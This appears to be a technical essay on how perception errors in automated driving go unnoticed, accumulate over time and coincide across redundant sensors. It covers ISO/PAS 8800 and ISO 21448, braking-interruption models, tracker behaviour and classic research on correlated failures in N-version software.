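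| Unhandled | Something recognises the problem, but no response follows | The image software marks the frames as overexposed, but the mark goes only to a log that a workshop reads at the next service |
| Mishandled | A response follows, but it is wrong or too late | The software stops trusting the camera and relies on the radar, which cannot report a stopped vehicle |

The car hits the trailer in all three cases, but a better monitor would help only in the first. In the second, the monitor works, but nobody connected it to the planner. In the third, the monitor and the connection both work, but the designers chose the wrong fallback.

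A response to an error can itself create a hazard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give example requirements for software that checks whether a car is on a permitted road. If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less until it has restored its calibration. On a motorway, slowing to 10 km/h could be more dangerous than the drift, because the car might well be hit from behind.

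### Hard cases

The new road sign that a network mistakes for another sign requiring a stop does not fit neatly into these categories. The trigger has occurred and the output is wrong, but no second sensor has corrected it. The error is compensated for only by luck, because the planner stops the car for either label.

The gap in the training data may not even be a functional insufficiency, because ISO defines functional insufficiencies as leading to hazardous behaviour. ISO uses "potential functional insufficiency" where nobody has yet established that a weakness can contribute to such behaviour, and one harmless stop does not establish it. Engineers would have to test the network on many more images of the sign, at other angles and in other light, to find out whether it sometimes classifies the sign as, say, a speed limit. The wrong label, however, is plainly an undetected error. Abrecht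 and colleagues suggest monitoring for unfamiliar data during operation, and such a monitor could flag the sign even though the car behaved correctly.

A weakness that the engineers know about can still be latent on the road. Hawkins explains that under ISO/PAS 8800 the developers of an AI system report its known insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, to the team responsible for the surrounding system. Suppose the detector's developers report the weakness in low sun, and the other team adds no countermeasure. Both teams know about the weakness, but the car still cannot detect when the sun has activated it. ISO 21448 describes insufficiencies as known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, but this is separate from whether a moving car can detect them. Conversely, a general monitor for unfamiliar images may flag a weakness that no engineer has thought of.

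Abrecht and colleagues also discuss electric scooters. Many training datasets were complete before scooters arrived, so detectors tend to label their riders as pedestrians. That label may be good enough for a planner that gives way to anyone near the road. But a rider at 20 km/h covers about 11 metres in two seconds, whereas a pedestrian at 5 km/h covers less than 3. A tracker that measures the rider's speed will correct the predicted path. If the tracker assumes walking pace instead, the weakness could stay hidden until a rider crosses from a distance that no pedestrian could have covered in time.

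### How ISO/PAS 8800 sorts errors

ISO/PAS 8800 puts faults and insufficiencies into a single causal chain. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Type Before Quality* that a triggering condition activates either a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an "AI error" that can propagate through the AI system. Mickle and Nelson (2025) trace an AI model's insufficiencies to its data, design or requirements in a set of training slides, *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*.

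The ISO document separates the root causes of errors (subclause 6.7.2) from "Error classification based on the safety impact" (6.7.3). Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) summarises the principle: an error's impact on safety determines whether it is acceptable. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of the document and assigns it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so a detector's developers need those engineers to tell them which errors the planner can tolerate.

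Mickle and Nelson give an example of a requirement that includes this judgement. The probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in succession must be below one in a million per hour. Single misses and misses of distant pedestrians do not count. Even this narrow target is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once in a million hours, a test must run for about 3 million hours without one (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, divided by 10⁻⁶ per hour). Mickle and Nelson add that the probability of an error may be impossible to calculate because the range of inputs is so complex, so developers supplement the number with qualitative requirements, such as evidence that the tests included enough different types of pedestrian.

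Sorting errors by their impact can also hide weaknesses. A missed detection that the radar always covers doesn't affect the car's behaviour, so it may rank low, even though it leaves the car relying on one sensor when its designers assumed two. ISO 26262 addresses this problem in hardware by counting latent faults, and insufficiencies may need an equivalent measure.

### The case for a latency metric

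The argument for such a metric has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Carmakers accept weaknesses in one sensor because another sensor covers them.
2. A covered weakness causes no visible misbehaviour, so a car can drive for years with less protection than its designers assumed.
3. The more often one element is already failing unnoticed, the more often a failure of the other will be dangerous.
4. The latent fault metric leaves out such weaknesses because it counts only random hardware faults, and limits on wrong outputs do not show whether anything in the car noticed them.
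5. Carmakers should therefore measure how often weaknesses go unnoticed when something activates them.

The first three premises are hard to dispute for any car that relies on redundancy. A metric in the spirit of the hardware one would leave out the weaknesses that are dangerous on their own and count the rest:

score = (covered errors that the car reports) / (all covered errors).

If the camera loses a vehicle ahead 50 times over 10,000 km while the radar keeps tracking it, and the software reports 40 of these disagreements, the score is 80%.

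Insufficiencies have no constant failure rate, so the hardware formula cannot be applied to them unchanged. The hardware calculations assume that faults occur at random times, whereas a weakness in a trained network is already present when the car is sold. The score above avoids this problem by counting errors on the road.

A more serious difficulty is that a score based on errors counted on the road depends on the driving conditions. Say that 40 of the 50 losses happened in low sun, where the software reported all of them, and 10 in fog, where it reported none. On a foggy coast the same car might have 10 losses in low sun and 40 in fog, and its score would fall from 80% to 20% although nothing in the car had changed. A standard could prescribe a fixed mix of conditions, but it would be hard to choose one. Abrecht and colleagues point out that any description of the operational design domain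 is coarse, that collected data can miss parts of it, and that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. The weights in the mix would be least certain for rare, severe events.

Scoring each condition separately avoids this problem. The car in the example scores 100% in low sun and 0% in fog wherever it drives, and engineers can also see from those two scores what to fix.

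Copies of a system share its weaknesses, which makes a high score less reassuring. Two identical memory chips rarely break in the same hour, but two copies of one detector will probably miss the same trailer, and software that compares them will then find no disagreement. Double hardware faults are so rare because their probability is the product of two small probabilities, but this calculation is not valid when one trigger can affect both elements. Shared weaknesses also have an advantage, since engineers who find a weakness in one car learn about every other car of that model.

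Restarting the car does not remove an insufficiency either, because the network stays the same. A start-up test in a dark garage also cannot reveal a weakness in low sun. The weakness remains until the manufacturer changes the software or restricts where the function may operate. Detection is still useful, because a car that recognises the problem can slow down or hand over to the driver while the condition lasts. The score would therefore measure how often the car has a chance to respond, not how soon anyone repairs the weakness.

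One practical obstacle is tracing an error to its cause, which a score for each condition requires. Priyadershi and colleagues altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including extra brightness, fog and rain, and examined how a driving model's planned path changed. Comparing clean and altered clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances, but a causal model fitted to the data linked only three to the path. A program trained to identify the disturbance from signals further along the processing chain was right about 30% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer, which would have scored 30.8%. Engineers who have only logs from customers' cars may not know what caused an error, unlike a test team that added the fog itself.

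The second obstacle is setting a target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI parts, but that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. Without those error rates, nobody can say whether a score of 80% in fog is good enough.

A single percentage for a whole car therefore looks premature, but engineers can already test one condition at a time. They can add glare or fog to recorded scenes, count the errors that other sensors compensate for, and check how many of those errors the car reports. The results will apply only to the conditions the engineers thought to test.

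### Parts classed as not safety-relevant

Engineers may also overlook a weakness because of the label on the part that contains it. Under ISO 26262, combinations of severity, exposure and controllability that fall below the lowest integrity level, ASIL A, are labelled QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that people in the industry mistakenly assume that a part labelled QM also cannot cause a hazard through inadequate performance.

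Under ISO 26262, a hazard's rating depends partly on how often the car is in the relevant situation, so a rare situation can lower the rating to QM. ISO 21448, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero, however rare the situation.

Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a Level 2 assistant that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, a car is on a similar-looking road close to a motorway, and the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The assistant offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. They rate the severity as S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), the exposure as E2 (low) and the controllability as C2 (normally controllable), which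 gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires further assessment because severity and controllability are above zero. Their analysis of causes includes a "latent learning problem" in the perception software.

Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, for illustration, that the remaining risk is too high. Their example therefore shows that a QM part can contribute to a hazard that needs assessment, but not that the risk is unacceptable in any real car.

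One possible reply is that the problem is the rating rather than the QM category. If the driver could not easily regain control, the controllability would be C3 and the same table would give ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves argue that hands-off driving undermines the driver's role as a safeguard, because drivers may not know where the function is supposed to work. A stricter rating would have brought the part under ISO 26262's safety requirements without a new framework.

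One could also reply that the standards already reflect the view of Abbaspour and colleagues. ISO 21448's screening does not exempt QM parts. ISO says the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant wherever safety requirements can foreseeably apply to an AI element, and Mickle and Nelson's procedure is to take every element that contains an AI model and then determine whether it can affect safety. If that reply is right, Abbaspour and colleagues are arguing against a habit among engineers, and they offer no figures on how common it is.

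Their example requirements also show how unsettled the targets for such parts are. The software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a permitted road, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a judgement, five a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, and a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false ones. The two limits are compatible only if one "false judgement" means an unbroken run of wrong scores, however long.

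The habit would be particularly risky for latent weaknesses. In the hands-off case, the hazard is rated QM because the situation is rare, which also makes it unlikely to occur during a test drive.

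## How brief errors add up during one encounter

A car approaching a stopped vehicle can tolerate a few missed detections. The number depends on how close together they are and when during the approach they occur.

*STEAM & MoSAFE*, by Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima, adds timing to the causal chain of ISO 21448. In STEAM (the "SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model"), an error sequence is the series of errors that an element makes during a scenario, and it is hazardous if it causes hazardous vehicle behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of hazardous error sequences. One pattern might cover every approach in which the detector misses the other vehicle for at least two seconds in total, in one stretch or in several.

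MoSAFE ("Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors") is a method for calculating these patterns. Engineers first work out which lapses in braking would cause a crash and how severe it would be. They then trace those lapses back through the planner and the tracker to the detector. The two steps need different information about the scene. Road friction matters in the first step because it changes the stopping distance, though it doesn't change the camera image. The obstacle's colour matters only in the second, since it may affect whether the camera picks the obstacle up.

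### A stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped 117.5 metres ahead. The planner aims to stop 5 metres short of it. At every moment it calculates the constant braking that this would take,

required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5)),

where v is the car's speed and d the distance to the vehicle. It brakes when the result reaches 1 m/s², and it can brake at up to 8 m/s². At the start the result is 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s² exactly, so the car brakes gently and stops after 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 s.

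If the vehicle drops off the object list, the planner treats the road as clear. The car stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s. When the vehicle reappears, the car has less room and more speed than planned, so it has to brake harder.

| Interruption of braking | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | Stops 5 m short |
| The first 6.8 s of the approach | 6.8 s | Stops 1.4 m short, after full braking |
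| Two, of 1.9 s and 2.1 s | 4.0 s | Hits the vehicle at 6 m/s |
| One, starting 11.5 m away | 2.39 s | Hits the vehicle at 6 m/s |
| One, starting about 8 m away | 1.97 s | Just touches the vehicle |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the two impacts at 6 m/s and the 1.97-second limit. The 6.8-second case and the starting distances follow from their equations. In the case with two interruptions, the first raises the required braking from 1 to 2 m/s², and after the second, even braking at 8 m/s² is not enough.

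An early interruption in detection does little harm because the car is already at its top speed and still has most of the 117.5 metres left. A late interruption is much worse because the car has slowed down and can speed up again towards the other vehicle. At 8 metres away, the car is travelling at about 2.5 m/s, and it accelerates if the vehicle disappears from the list of detected objects.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that any set of interruptions in braking can be replaced by a single one of the same total length that is at least as dangerous. The shortest total that can cause contact is therefore 1.97 seconds, which contains 19 whole steps. If braking fails in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, the car cannot hit the vehicle, however the interruptions are arranged, but if it fails in 19 or more, the car may hit it. This limit is deliberately cautious. The car in the second row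 of the table goes without braking for 68 steps and still stops.

The same calculation gives limits for injuries. An impact at up to 5.3 m/s falls into the lowest severity class, S0, and an interruption must exceed 2.29 seconds to cause a harder impact. These limits are conservative too, because the calculation treats the impact speed as the change in the car's own speed. If the two vehicles have the same mass, the real change is about half as large.

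### Tracing the misses back to the detector

The next step is to find which perception errors would interrupt the braking for that long. MoSAFE does this using the weakest precondition, a computer science term for the least restrictive condition that guarantees a given result. Here it means the complete set of error sequences at an element's input that would produce a given pattern at its output. Engineers start at the brakes and work backward, finding this set for each element in turn.

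Whenever the vehicle is missing from the object list, the planner does not brake the car, so 19 steps without braking correspond to exactly 19 steps with the vehicle missing.

The tracker is harder to analyze because it bridges short gaps, which makes the exact set of dangerous detector sequences awkward to write down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use a larger set that contains it. In their model, the tracker can remove misses but never add any, so 19 missing steps on the list require at least 19 misses by the detector. Fewer than 19 missed detections in 150 frames cannot cause a crash. The result is a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, in which each node is a pattern over time instead of a single event.

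The backward reasoning stops at the neural network because nobody can deduce which images will lead to 19 misses. Engineers have to estimate from test drives how often this pattern occurs. They sort the drives by conditions such as vehicle type and weather, make an estimate for each group, and weight the estimates by how common those conditions are on the road.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers can estimate the risk from a detector's misses without knowing what triggers them, although ISO 21448 asks engineers to identify triggering conditions. A detector may miss a vehicle because of the vehicle's surroundings or because of image noise that nobody could describe. The argument is convincing as long as the test drives resemble real traffic. To repair the detector, however, it helps to know the triggers, because different triggers call for different remedies, as Abrecht and colleagues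 point out.

### How a tracker repairs errors and hides them

The tracker in this model has a "keep alive" rule. It deletes an object only after a set number of consecutive misses, and a single detection resets the count. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a similar case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

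With a limit of nine, one detection in every nine frames is enough to keep a vehicle on the list. The detector could miss the vehicle 89% of the time and be close to failing altogether, yet the object list would look normal and the car would brake normally. *Failing to Learn* (2017) looked for such hidden misses by comparing the tracks with the raw detections.

Designers cannot simply make the tracker keep objects through longer gaps in detection. The model assumes that the true distance is available during a gap, but a real tracker has to extrapolate from the object's last known movement. If the vehicle ahead brakes during the gap, the tracker will overestimate the distance. It would also keep phantom objects for longer.

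More sophisticated trackers calculate the probability that each object exists, and they usually assume that misses are independent of one another. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their example from real driving data, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three time steps, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure of the car beforehand and expects the detector to miss a real car 5% of the time. Three independent misses have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which is much less than the 1 in 1,000 chance that the car was never there. The tracker's estimate that the car exists falls to

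(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11.

If the tracker allows for cars that stay undetectable for several steps at a time, the estimate falls only to 0.875. In practice, this change raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak lidar detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector had few unexpected misses left to correct, partly because their tracker already accounted for hidden objects.

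When a tracker drops an object, the harm can continue after the object is detected again. In highway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average.

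The 19-miss limit depends on a tracker that never adds misses, but many trackers require several detections before they accept a new object. If such a tracker deletes the vehicle after a run of missed detections, the vehicle stays off the list for extra steps after detection resumes. Fewer than 19 missed detections could therefore leave the vehicle off the list for 19 steps.

### Relaxing the model's assumptions

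The example assumes perfect estimates of distance and speed and no reaction delay. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that a realistic analysis should include the delay by starting the scenario before the car needs to brake and lengthening each interruption by the car's reaction time. If engineers counted the wait for a returning object as part of the delay, this method would cover that too.

Wrong estimates of distance or speed make the car brake too weakly, which is much less dangerous than not braking at all, according to their calculation. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, which corresponds to underestimating its own speed by about 7%, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even at half the required braking, the overshoot is under 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap. The planner keeps recalculating, so it makes up for weak braking early on by braking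 harder later, but it can't do this for a vehicle that hasn't been detected.

When missed detections and speed errors are independent and both are rare, the chance of a crash is roughly the sum of the chances that each causes one. This approximation is unsafe for redundant sensors that can fail together, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima say such failures need explicit modelling.

They also tested the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. The software had its own braking limits and delays, and a normal stop took 56 frames. The model predicted that this car could safely miss 7 frames, plus 9 that the tracker would bridge, for a total of 16. The researchers then deleted the other vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each length. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17 runs with 24 and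 in all 100 with 27.

The prediction was therefore on the safe side, mainly because the car accelerates as hard as it can during a gap in the model but accelerated less hard in the simulation. The car went from always stopping to always crashing when the gap grew by only four frames, so a detector whose longest gap is 20 frames may look safe in every test while having very little margin.

The test did not include scattered misses, because the theorem implies that one continuous gap is the worst case. The test therefore confirms the limit for continuous gaps but not the claim that scattered misses are milder. That claim could be wrong if the tracker is slow to confirm detections.

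Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied the approach to six scenarios, including a vehicle merging in front and a stop-controlled junction. The approach does not work for driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks. People cannot interpret the data passed between the parts of such a system, so engineers cannot specify which patterns in the data are dangerous.

### Why a 95% detection rate is not enough

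Suppose the detector in the 15 m/s example detects the vehicle in 95% of frames, a figure that Hawkins' use case for the British Standards Institution (BSI) applies to stop signs. The detector then misses the vehicle in an average of 7.5 out of 150 frames.

If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of 19 or more is

Σ C(150, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 19 to 150, ≈ 0.00019,

where C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 150. This is about 1.9 approaches in 10,000, and hardly any of those would end in a crash because the misses would be scattered.

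Now suppose the misses cluster by object. The detector recognises 95% of stopped vehicles in every frame and never recognises the other 5%, which might be flat grey trailers. It still detects vehicles in 95% of frames overall. But in 5 approaches out of 100 it misses the vehicle throughout, and the car hits it at 15 m/s without braking. Approaches with 19 or more misses are about 260 times as common as before.

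Real detectors probably lie in between, and a Markov chain can describe them with two states, "detected" and "missed", and a fixed probability of switching from each to the other at every frame. If a missed vehicle has a 10% chance per frame of being detected again, gaps last ten frames, or one second, on average. To keep the overall rate at 95%, a detected vehicle must then have about a 0.5% chance per frame of being lost. With these values, roughly one approach in ten contains an unbroken gap of 19 frames or more. Independent misses would almost never produce a gap that long, though many of these gaps would come early enough to be harmless.

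Hawkins starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, rather than missed frames, and notes that the system's architect can specify how many frames of detection each sign needs. But the requirement for the detector gives only the share of frames in which signs must be detected, which Hawkins converts into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector can reach that figure whether its misses are scattered or concentrated on a few signs.

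### How strongly real errors cluster

Detectors sometimes miss an object for a single frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies frames in which a detector's confidence in an object drops although it was high in the frames before and after. Trackers easily compensate for such misses.

Other misses last for as long as the object is in view. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) found that the detector supplied with a tracking benchmark never detected 18% of the people in it. When the researchers discarded the least confident 10% of detections, the share never detected rose to 55%. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2017, so these percentages are out of date, but they show that misses can be concentrated on particular people.

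Newer detectors can still miss the same vehicle for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three perception systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, produced no matching detection for a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another recording, it missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames at two frames per second, or about 19 seconds. The study counts a detection more than 2 metres from the object's true position as a miss, so some long misses may be badly placed detections. These individual examples show that long misses happen, but not how often.

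Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, offer indirect evidence from a larger sample. They ran the lidar detector CenterPoint on 6,019 nuScenes frames and checked for missed road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one in 15.25% of frames. They then trained a program to predict misses from the detector's internal signals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds later. The similar scores suggest that misses do not come and go at random, since that should make them much harder to predict 1.5 seconds ahead.

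Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as one possible reason. Another is that a crowded street is still crowded 1.5 seconds later, so the detector may miss a different person each time. Their data record only whether a frame contains a miss, not whether the detector missed the same object again. Both scores are also fairly low.

Detection does not always improve as the car gets closer, so misses can come late, when they do more harm. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a case from a rainy night in which the detector's confidence rose at first and then dropped again.

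*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and generated missed detections with a two-state chain like the one above. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. A car with a poor detector could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such chains to real data in *PEM*. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and estimated separate switching probabilities for different distances, directions and degrees of occlusion. They then used the fitted chains in simulated drives. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with only a camera came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, while the car with lidar never did.

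The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar, however, so missed detections were not the explanation. Instead, it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the software did not foresee a collision. The result for weak braking in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example was more reassuring because the obstacle there is always in the car's path, so a wrong distance changes only how hard the car brakes. A sideways error can make the software place the obstacle outside the path, which has the same effect as missing it.

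### Scoring whole sequences

Researchers have proposed several scores that take time or consequences into account. A simple one is the longest interval without a detection, which Piazzoni and colleagues compare with how close the simulated car came to the obstacle. *The missing link* (2021) defines patterns of dangerous errors, such as misses within 20 metres of the car, and leaves harmless errors out of the safety case. Czarnecki and Kuwajima later built on this safety argument.

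Other scores measure how stable a detector's output is from frame to frame. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) introduced a Stability Index in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* that covers the detector's confidence and its estimates of an object's position, size and heading. They point out that the usual accuracy scores do not measure this stability. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) applies a similar idea to software that maps lane lines and other road features as a vehicle drives. Its "presence" score gives a feature 1 point if the software detects it in both of two frames or in neither, and half a point if the software detects it in only one.

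A detector can be stable and still unsafe. The presence rule gives a full score when the software misses a feature in both frames, so a detector that never recognised the flat trailer would be perfectly stable by this measure, yet more dangerous than one that recognised it intermittently. Checks for temporal consistency share this limitation. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), for example, found that plausibility checks catch brief position errors well but do worse the longer the errors persist.

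Scores based on consequences avoid this problem. *EPSM* (2025) weights each missed object by how necessary it was to detect it and how severe a collision would be. It looks at detection alone and leaves tracking out. Kaul and colleagues instead follow each error for as long as it lasts and translate it into braking. For a phantom object, they calculate in each frame how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it,

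braking = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Multiplying the average by the duration gives the False Speed Reduction. A phantom that called for 1.46 m/s² over 24 frames (12 seconds) scored 17.5 m/s. Another called for 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and scored 9.5 m/s.

Accounting for how long errors last can reverse a comparison between systems. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced 36,239 phantom cars, fewer than CenterPoint's 40,172. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and required a stronger response, so their scores added up to about 60,000 m/s, compared with 40,000 m/s for CenterPoint. These scores are useful for ranking but do not predict how a car would behave, since the worst phantom scored 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is more speed than any road car could lose.

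Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the Maximum Deceleration Rate, the hardest braking required at any moment during the miss. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds they chose for critical errors. Even the errors above the thresholds are often irrelevant, because the calculation ignores lanes. In about 90% of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes, the missed vehicle was outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. They therefore recommend using the scores to find cases worth a closer look, not to certify a system as safe.

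The score for missed objects also leaves out how misses build on one another. The vehicle that BEVFusion missed for 16 seconds scored 2.4 m/s², well below the critical threshold of 4 m/s², because it and the recorded car both slowed to a stop. The recorded car slowed because BEVFusion was not driving it. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model, a car that relied on BEVFusion alone would have held its speed or accelerated.

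## When several sensors are wrong together

A second sensor is the usual protection against misses that last many seconds, but it also hides the first sensor's weakness until a condition arises in which both fail.

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar channel, and each misses about 1 vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same vehicle is about 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

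Now suppose that 1% of encounters share a difficult condition, such as heavy spray, in which each channel misses 9% of vehicles. In all other encounters each misses only 0.01%. The overall miss rate of each channel is

0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.001,

the same as before. But the rate at which both miss is

0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081,

or 81 in a million. Tests of each channel on its own cannot reveal the difference. Even the correlation coefficient between the two channels' misses is only 0.08, which most people would dismiss as weak. It is more informative to ask what happens once the camera has missed a vehicle. The radar then misses it too 8.1% of the time, instead of 0.1%.

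In a million encounters, the camera misses 999 vehicles. The radar detects 918 of them, and nobody in the car notices those camera misses. Outside the spray, the merged object list omits a vehicle only once in 100 million encounters, so a test programme that happened to avoid spray would make the car look almost perfect. In ISO 21448 terms, each channel has a multiple-point functional insufficiency, and the same spray triggers both.

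### Why separate designs fail together

Engineers worked out the theory of such coincidences for software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers hoped the programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally do not. Imagine all the programs that people might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. For two programs picked at random,

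P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate of one program and Var(θ) is the variance of θ over the inputs that occur in use. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so on average the programs fail independently only in that case. In the example with the spray, p² contributes 1 in a million and the variance contributes the other 80.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with a probability of 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, not 25%. The gap is small because the two conditions differ little, but it can be enormous when failures are rare. Using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, in which one program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that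 five programs with a majority vote would be about 100 times as reliable as one. If the programs failed independently, the gain would be more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion runs would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single detector. If 60% of all possible detectors would miss a particular object, one picked at random has a 60% chance of missing it. The chance rises to 65% for a majority vote among three randomly picked detectors and 68% for a vote among five.

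Hardware engineers arrived at the same result. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same type, either of which can do the job alone. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers often express this as a β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from a common cause. Littlewood cites hardware estimates between 0.07 and 0.4. A system that needs two of its three components to work, and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, could tolerate each component failing on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent. With realistic common causes, the limit is nearer 0.5%.

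Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. In the car example, if engineers eliminated every miss outside the spray, each channel's miss rate would fall from 999 to 900 in a million, but both channels would still miss the same vehicle 81 times in a million. The share of each channel's misses that coincide with the other's would rise from 8.1% to 9%.

What helps is making the channels find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that developers deliberately build by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

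P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B)).

The covariance is positive if the two methods are more likely to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Negative covariance makes the pair more reliable than it would be if the channels failed independently. In the table, 1% of encounters are difficult for each channel and the miss rates are the same as above, so only the overlap between the two sets of difficult encounters changes.

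| Overlap between the two difficult conditions | Both miss, per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81 |
| One tenth | 8.3 |
| One hundredth, as chance would give | 1.0 |
| None | 0.19 |

An overlap of one tenth makes joint misses eight times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. For systems that need two of three versions to work, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for how best to divide the methods among the versions, unless they made assumptions that nobody can verify in practice.

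### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program. They estimated that the million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of operation.

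Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On each of two tests, eight programs failed together.

Pairs of programs varied greatly in how often they failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those 323 tests. If the two had failed independently, fewer than one shared failure would have been expected. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on a test that any Virginia program also failed. Someone who picked two programs could have got excellent protection or almost none, and could not have predicted which from the programs' separate failure rates.

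About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Such points can form either of two angles, and more than one programmer forgot the second. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of the same tests. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification.

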